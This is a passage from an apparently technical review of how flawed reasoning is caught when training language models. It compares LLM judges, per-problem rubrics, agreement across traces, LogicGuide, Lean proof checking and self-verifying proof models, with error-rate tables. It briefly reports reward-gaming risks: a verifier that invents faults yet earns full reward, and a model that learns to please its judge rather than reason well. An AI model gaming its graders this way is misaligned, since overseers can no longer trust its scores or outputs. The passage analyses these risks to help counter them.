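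The remaining errors are concentrated in the hardest problems:

| Benchmark | Flawed before | Flawed after | Sound solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| AIME 2024 | 41% | 3% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 45% | 2% | 13% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 6% | 16% |

Even this judge is not enough if sound traces are very rare. If only 5% of the traces with correct answers are sound, multiplying the odds of 1 to 19 by 28 gives about 3 to 2, so 40% of the accepted traces would still be flawed.

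The setting also favoured the judge, whose prompt contained a standard answer and a detailed description of the six kinds of flaw. Gemini had drafted the first version of that list of flaws, and the annotators were allowed to consult large models, so the judge's verdicts and the annotators' were not fully independent. The judge was also asked for "imprecise points", which may be why it rejected so many solutions that people considered sound. Ren and colleagues' panel of judges did worse, missing 39% of the solutions that experts had labelled as shortcuts.

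Telling a language model the correct answer may not help it much in finding faulty reasoning steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models look for faulty steps with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Across three types of error, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference.

### Rubrics for individual problems

A rubric lists, for the judge, what a complete solution to a given problem must contain. The "Miracle Steps" researchers had Gemini write a 10-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems, after removing those where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference. The rubrics were meant to allow any valid method. For example, a proof that four points form a square might earn 6 points for establishing enough properties and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion.

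Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its scores. Running this model on every solution takes much less compute. Its F1 score for finding flawed solutions was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 0.55 for an untrained small judge. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed, so filtering by its scores would still let flawed solutions through.

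The researchers used the rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. This measure counts a correct answer only if Gemini also accepts the reasoning. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%. Miracle steps, the unexplained jumps to a correct result, fell by 71%.

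Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model, and judged the outcome, so the trained model might have learned to score well with Gemini rather than to reason well. The human labels provide some reassurance, because Gemini did not accept flawed solutions more often when they came from the rubric-trained model. It accepted 1 of 153 from that model and 8 of 152 from the answer-trained one.

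Pass@1024 is still sensitive to rare mistakes by the judge. If a model produces ten flawed solutions with the right answer and the judge has a 3% chance of accepting each one, the problem has a 26% chance of counting as solved.

The human labels also suggest a smaller improvement than the headline figures. With four attempts per question from each model, annotators found 251 sound and 152 flawed solutions from the answer-trained model, and 304 sound and 153 flawed ones from the rubric-trained model. Rubric training produced more sound solutions but hardly changed the number of flawed ones, so the flawed share among correct answers fell only from 38% to 33%. The 71% figure comes from Gemini's counts, which leave out any flawed solution that Gemini had given full marks, and this could favour a model trained to earn high marks.

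### Agreement across traces

If mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, a developer can find them by comparing attempts. Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, generates five traces for each problem and removes steps that contain unusually few of the terms that recur across the traces. A language model then turns each trace into a graph of steps and logical connections, and the method discards connections with little support across the five graphs. The model writes a new trace from the combined graph.

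The comparison needs no reference solution, but it requires five traces, five graphs and a new trace for each training example. It also assumes that flawed steps tend to be specific to one sample, which is not always true. Suppose a developer keeps any step that appears in at least three of five independent traces. A mistake the model makes 20% of the time is then kept 6% of the time, but a mistake it makes 70% of the time is kept 84% of the time. Filtering by agreement therefore makes common mistakes more common. All four leading models in the "Miracle Steps" study overlooked the same possible orders of the rectangles' corners, so comparing their solutions would not have revealed the omission.

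Filtering traces by agreement can also remove good reasoning, because if one trace contains an unusual but valid argument, its vocabulary and steps will look like errors. Answer filtering would keep such an argument, and this kind of variety was one of the main benefits in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

### Certified steps in logic problems

A formal system can check whether a step follows from earlier ones without relying on a model to judge it. Poesia and colleagues built an early tool of this kind, LogicGuide, in 2023. The language model translates a problem's assumptions and goal into a formal language. For each inference, a theorem prover then lists the statements that validly follow, and the model must choose from that list. The model writes an ordinary sentence after each formal step.

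The researchers tested this on PrOntoQA, whose true/false questions are easy to guess. They ran two rounds of STaR with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, using 200 problems that needed one to five inferences. Training on every unguided trace with a correct answer did not meaningfully improve accuracy. With LogicGuide, training on all traces with correct answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, although some of those traces ended in a guess after a few valid steps. Training only on fully certified traces raised it to as much as 86%.

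The certificate covers the inferences but not the translation into formal statements. A model might omit a "not" when it formalises a sentence, and every later step would follow correctly from the wrong assumption. In the experiments, only 1.6% of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer. More often, a translation error left the model unable to conclude anything, for example because it had written "sees" in one place and "see" in another.

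Some of the benefit carried over to questions without formal translations. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.5% on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions from admission tests. Its score rose to 58.3% after training on its correct solutions to logic problems written without LogicGuide, and to 65% after training on solutions written with it.

### Proof checkers such as Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that covers much more mathematics. A user states a theorem formally and proves it with a series of commands, called tactics. Each tactic must either finish the current goal or turn it into simpler goals, and Lean accepts the theorem only when no goals remain. One invalid step makes the proof fail, even if the conclusion happens to be correct. For example, a proof that cancels x from both sides of x × x = 2 × x must also establish that x is not 0.

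Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem expresses the original question. If a model declares the numbers in a problem as natural numbers, Lean's division rounds down, so 7/2 equals 3. A theorem about such numbers can have a valid proof and still give the wrong answer to a question about fractions. If the formal assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Lean also checks only the formal text, so an accompanying explanation in English can contain errors even when the proof is valid.

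In medicine or law, a developer would have to supply the relevant facts as assumptions. If the developer wrongly included the assumption that a lack of vitamin A causes rickets, a checker would accept any valid argument based on it.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. It starts with about 17,800 theorems that already have formal statements, which avoids much of the translation problem. A model writes a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence with a Lean tactic, without seeing feedback from Lean. If every tactic works and a second model confirms that the sentences match the formal proof, all steps count as correct. Otherwise, the first failing step and all later steps count as incorrect.

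The positive labels appear much more reliable than the negative ones. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Tactics often fail for technical reasons, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction, even when the mathematics is right.

The second model tries to separate technical failures from mathematical errors, and the researchers removed proofs whose first failure was technical. The auditor still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining classes of error. Filtering with Lean would therefore keep few bad proofs but discard many good ones.

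The final set has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 step labels, none made by humans. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B as a verifier that reads only ordinary language. The verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K. Training on PRM800K's human labels worked better on ProcessBench, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. ProcessBench's solutions are shorter, like those in PRM800K, and a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

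### Models that check their own proofs

Another approach leaves proofs in ordinary language and trains models to grade them. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 problems that require proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for serious flaws. The researchers then trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and score it. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score.

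This reward has the same weakness as answer filtering. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent the faults it described, and still earn full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After they added its ratings to the reward, the average quality the meta-verifier assigned to the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before.

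The proof generator also learned to assess its own work. Its reward weights the proof at 0.76 and an honest, accurate self-assessment at 0.24, so reporting an error earns a higher reward than leaving it out. As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. They gave a score of 1 to proofs with no confirmed faults, and they sent unclear cases to people or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

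For the hardest contest problems, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built on this design. Its system, which used versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 out of 42 in the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It accepted a proof only if two versions of the model each gave it full marks eight times.

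They also tested other rules on 300 proofs, mostly difficult cases with high scores. They used a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to decide which proofs were correct.

| Checking models | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
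| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| The same two versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| The same two versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting four fifths of the correct proofs is acceptable in a contest, where the system can keep revising a rejected proof, but it is a more serious loss for a developer collecting training data. The contest run also took a lot of computing, about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems, including the time spent writing and revising the proofs.

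Extra judgments don't help when the models share a mistake. One of the 25 accepted proofs relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its result. The proof still received full marks in all 24 judgments from three versions of the model. At the Olympiad, the system's verifier and the outside jury both overrated the proofs for problems 3 and 6, which official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based checking.

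Four leading commercial models also mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 held-out proofs in the LeanPRM test, although some of the test's own labels for those proofs may be wrong. More varied training data may reduce such overlaps. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains verifiers on proofs that vary in problem source, generating model, style and type of error, and reports better judgments across several proof styles.
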